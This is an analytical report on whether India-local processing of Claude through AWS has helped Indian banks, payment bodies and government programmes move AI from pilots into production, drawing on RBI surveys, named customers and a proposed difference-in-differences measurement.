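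Securing demand for future data centres in India is a more likely reason for Amazon's October launch than filling empty ones. Amazon plans to spend heavily in the country and will need customers for the buildings it opens by 2030. Deccan Herald reported that AWS's Sandeep Dutta called India a very strategic market and stood by the company's investments there. Banks that build systems around a model in Mumbai now will probably still be paying for AWS when the new buildings open. Idle AI chips are an unlikely reason for the launch, because Amazon's largest AI customer was short of computing capacity in 2026.

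Customer demand is the hardest of these explanations to leave out. AWS and Anthropic wouldn't keep copies of three models in two cities if customers were content with the cheaper global profile. The sellers' statements about demand are weak evidence by themselves, but Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also spent money on similar commitments in India. All of these companies could have overestimated the market, which will only become clear from how much customers use the service.

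## Has it moved regulated institutions from trials to full use?

There is no public evidence yet that it has. Two months after the October launch, no Indian bank, insurer, telecoms operator or public body appears to have announced a working system that runs Claude through the India profile. Some of the institutions Anthropic names were using Claude before the profile existed. Surveys of Indian finance also emphasize skills, cost and data quality more than where a model runs.

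Sandeep Dutta of AWS said at the launch that for India's most regulated industries, data residency is "the parameter that decides whether AI stays confined to pilots", Business Standard reported. In August, Shinde described control over location as the difference between evaluating AI and deploying it. Nitin Bawankule, OpenAI's head of enterprise sales in India, made a weaker claim about his own company's models, telling eWeek that local inference was "a key part" of adopting AI with confidence.

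In a pilot, the Pune bank might give Claude 200 old loan files and have an officer check every summary. In production, Claude would handle 50,000 live files a month, with a permanent budget, a named owner and a plan for failures. Some customers can't make that move without local processing, such as a broker whose regulator forbids processing abroad. Dutta makes the broader claim that location is the deciding factor for regulated industries in general.

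### What the named organisations do with Claude

| Organisation | What is known | Using Claude before October? | Using the India profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Tested the private preview | At least in the preview | Tested it |
| CRED | Programs with Claude Code; tested the private preview | Yes | Tested it |
| NPCI | Is building its AiNxt platform with Claude | Yes | Unclear |
| Axis Bank, IndusInd Bank | Anthropic's August announcement counted them as users | Yes | Unclear |
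| Kotak Bank | Its chief executive welcomed the service | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mahindra Group | Wants to extend Claude across the group | Unclear | Intends to |
| TCS | Sells Claude projects to regulated clients | Yes | Unclear |

Rediff listed Reliance, CRED, TCS and NPCI together as already using or building with the new Indian service. It did not distinguish between a test, a sales partnership and a software project that may also use other models.

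CRED's use of Claude is better documented than the other preview customer's. When Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office in February, CRED said Claude Code had helped it deliver features faster and test more of its code, according to People Matters. That work needs little customer data, and CRED was doing it eight months before the India profile opened. CRED may have tried something more sensitive in the preview, but neither company appears to have disclosed the task, the data or the results.

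It is unclear which Reliance business took part. The group's businesses range from oil refining and shops to the telecoms operator Jio. Processing requests in India would remove a legal obstacle if Jio used Claude to answer subscribers' complaints, but it would matter much less for forecasting diesel sales.

The most important name on the list is the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which operates the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the system Indians use to send money instantly between bank accounts. On 9 September, NPCI launched AiNxt, a platform on which organisations can build AI agents. Mathrubhumi reported that Anthropic's Irina Ghose said at the same conference that NPCI was building the platform on Claude. An NPCI executive confirmed this in October.

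However, AiNxt lets users bring their own model, according to Business Standard's *NPCI launches two new agentic AI platforms* (2026), so a bank could use it without calling Claude. NPCI also launched it almost four weeks before Claude requests could stay in India, so the lack of local processing didn't prevent the launch. It may, however, have limited what early users could do with Claude. There is no public information on how many agents run on AiNxt or whether any handle real payment records.

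In September, NPCI put another project, UPI's AI protocol, on hold while it worked on safeguards. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) lists the concerns as user protection, governance standards and liability when agents go rogue. Running the model in India doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent sends money to the wrong person. NPCI is also developing a registry to verify AI agents that make payments.

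Axis Bank and IndusInd Bank are harder to fit with Dutta's claim. Shinde's August report, two months before the India profile opened, listed both as already using Claude across their operations, along with NPCI and Godrej Industries. The banks may have been running only trials, in which case Dutta could still be right about them. Otherwise, they had found a way to use Claude without Indian processing, perhaps by keeping customer data out of their prompts or by judging that the law allowed processing abroad.

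Axis Bank was using some form of AI in regulated work by then. In May, Axis Bank (2026) launched AI tools that help business customers update their details and complete the periodic identity checks required of banks. It is unclear whether these tools use Claude. Business Today's *HDFC Bank bets big on AI with in house GenAI platform 'Neev'* (2026) reported in July that HDFC Bank was extending its own platform to customer service, lending and wealth management. These examples concern AI in general, but they show that some large Indian banks did not wait for Claude to become available in Mumbai before using AI.

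The remaining statements are expressions of interest. Ashok Vaswani, who runs Kotak Bank, called local inference a positive step "as we all explore how these technologies can responsibly serve customers", according to NDTV. Mohit Kapoor of Mahindra, which is best known for cars and tractors but also owns a lender, said local processing would let the group scale Claude "with confidence". TCS, which earns money by meeting demand from regulated industries, reported that this demand is growing.

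### Government use

Anthropic's August statement said local inference "opens the door" to deeper public-sector work, but named no state or health programme that had gone through.

The nearest examples date from February. Anthropic reported that the statistics ministry had launched a server that lets users of AI systems query official national statistics. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems, so it isn't tied to Claude. Official statistics are also public, so where the model runs is largely irrelevant.

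Anthropic's other example is a helpline that uses Claude to update people on court cases and to translate and summarise legal documents. Processing in India could matter for this service because family disputes and bail applications can contain very private information. But the helpline was running months before the October launch, and it is unclear whether it has since moved to the India profile. Government purchases usually leave records of tenders and awards, so a large government deployment should become visible in time.

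### What holds Indian banks back

The best independent evidence comes from two surveys in a committee report published by the Reserve Bank of India (2025). The central bank's supervision department sent a short questionnaire on AI use, technical infrastructure and governance to 612 banks, non-bank lenders and other institutions between February and May 2025. Together, these institutions held close to 90 per cent of the sector's assets.

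Only 127 of the institutions, or 20.8 per cent, were using or developing AI. This figure overstates actual use because it includes institutions that were still developing a single application. The smallest urban cooperative banks reported no use, and 27 per cent of the 171 non-bank lenders reported some. Larger banks used AI more, but mostly as simple rule-based systems or in early experiments with advanced models.

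The Reserve Bank's financial technology department surveyed 76 banks, lenders and technology companies, then interviewed technology or data chiefs at 55 of them. It found that 67 per cent were exploring at least one use of generative AI. Most of these projects were experiments such as internal chatbots. Institutions hesitated to use generative AI with customers because the data was sensitive and the models could be biased or hard to explain.

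Respondents cited a shortage of skilled staff, high costs, a lack of good data, insufficient computing power and legal uncertainty as barriers. Many also had trouble getting well-structured data out of old systems. The written list of barriers doesn't include data location, but institutions wanted guidance on several subjects, including cross-border data flow, privacy, bias and the use of outside language models.

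The location of processing may still have mattered. A compliance officer worried about sending loan files to Virginia might have answered "legal uncertainty" or "data privacy", and the Reserve Bank found that institutions saw privacy as one of the main risks. Most respondents were also using simpler models, which raise no question of foreign processing if the bank runs them itself. Location could matter a great deal to the few banks ready to use Claude on customer records but have little effect on the results of a survey dominated by institutions with no AI.

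But the timing counts against Dutta's stronger claim. Google had offered Indian processing for Gemini 1.5 Flash since October 2024, and in the first half of 2025 the Reserve Bank still found mostly experiments. Flash was a lighter model, so a better one might have persuaded more banks, but local processing alone hadn't been enough to move most of them past experiments.

Many institutions also lacked the controls needed to run AI safely at scale. Of the 127 using or developing it, only 18 per cent (about 23) kept audit logs, 21 per cent checked whether a model's data or performance was drifting, and 14 per cent monitored performance in real time. Bedrock can supply some of the missing logs, but the Pune bank would still have to measure how often Claude misreads a salary slip and decide who should stop the system when it does.

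More recent but less reliable surveys suggest that use has grown quickly. The banking technology firm Zeta surveyed 40 executives at 18 large banks and non-bank lenders. According to Business Standard's *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (2026), seven in ten chief data officers said their banks actively used AI, and 30 per cent had deployed it at scale. They used it mainly for tasks that people could review, such as customer support, fraud detection and document handling, and much less for whole processes or decisions with serious consequences.

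Zeta sells technology to banks, and its sample is tiny. If the survey included one chief data officer from each of the 18 institutions, 30 per cent would be about five people. The results are still informative because Business Standard published them three weeks before Claude's Indian launch, when some banks had already moved past pilots but were holding back where mistakes would be serious. Their caution could reflect worries about where data is processed, since high-stakes work often involves sensitive data, but it could also reflect doubts about reliability.

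KPMG reported in March that Indian banks were increasingly matching foreign peers in moving AI from pilots to use across the business, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI-led operating models boost Indian banks* (2026). KPMG's report drew on 110 chief executives worldwide, so it may include few Indians. Deloitte's survey of several industries found that 94 per cent of Indian organisations expected to spend more on AI over the next year, but only 0 to 4 per cent rated their expertise as high, compared with 2 to 8 per cent globally.

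Reserve Bank governor Sanjay Malhotra told a banking conference on 11 August that many banks in the room were already deploying AI, according to Prokerala's *AI can make more Indians bankable, to shape this decade of banking* (2026). He said the banks that succeed will be those that understand the technology and remain accountable for it, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra Says AI Success For Banks Depends On Accountability*. Changing a profile in AWS does not give a bank that understanding or accountability.

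### News since the launch

The announcements since 5 October mostly concern suppliers and plans. A week after the launch, the IT services company HCLTech agreed to set up a business unit devoted to Anthropic and a centre for developing AI agents, according to The New Indian Express' *HCLTech partners with Anthropic to expand enterprise AI deployment with safety controls* (2026). The partnership is global, and HCLTech is not a regulated institution. Deccan Chronicle's *India's Payments Authority NPCI Forms Unit To Push into AI, Blockchain Tech* (2026) reported that NPCI formed a unit in November to work on AI and blockchain.

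Public complaints about the India profile seem as scarce as success stories. That could mean it works well or that few customers have sent much traffic through it.

Two months is a short time for a bank, which may need to amend its contract with AWS, complete a security review, test the model on its own files and get approval from a risk committee. A bank that started on 5 October could be making good progress and still have nothing to announce. Banks also tend to keep quiet about their internal systems, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that the service has had no effect.

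### How to measure the effect

A count of requests through the India profile wouldn't show whether institutions had moved from trials to full use. If the Pune bank already ran Claude in production through the global profile and then switched to the India profile, the count would rise even though no pilot had moved into production. Researchers need to follow individual projects and apply the same definition of production to each, such as the use of live customer records, a permanent budget and no planned end date.

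Researchers also need a comparison group, because models improve and prices fall regardless of data residency. Pilots that use no customer data are a good choice, since processing location should hardly affect them. Suppose researchers followed 100 pilots that use customer data and 100 that don't for six months before local processing arrived, and another 100 of each kind for six months afterwards. The figures below are invented.

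| Type of pilot | Reached production before | Reached production after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| With customer data | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Without customer data | 20 | 28 | 8 |

The pilots with customer data had 15 extra successes, but the other pilots improved by 8 without needing local processing, so 7 is a better estimate of its effect than 15. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount. The new personal data law makes that assumption less certain, because banks preparing for May 2027 may speed up or delay only the projects that involve customers.

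Google and OpenAI introduced local models in July and August, so a "before" period that ran to October would include months when banks already had a good alternative to Claude. Researchers could end the period in June to measure the effect of local processing in general. To isolate Claude's contribution, they would have to record which model each project used and whether the bank had first tried another model in India.

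Banks should also write down what is blocking each pilot before they get access to the India profile, because afterwards it is easy to credit whatever changed most recently. If the Pune bank recorded that data may not leave India, and the loan assistant goes live three months after the switch, Dutta's explanation is a good one. But if the recorded problem is that the assistant misreads one salary slip in twenty, moving the model to Hyderabad won't get the assistant out of the pilot.
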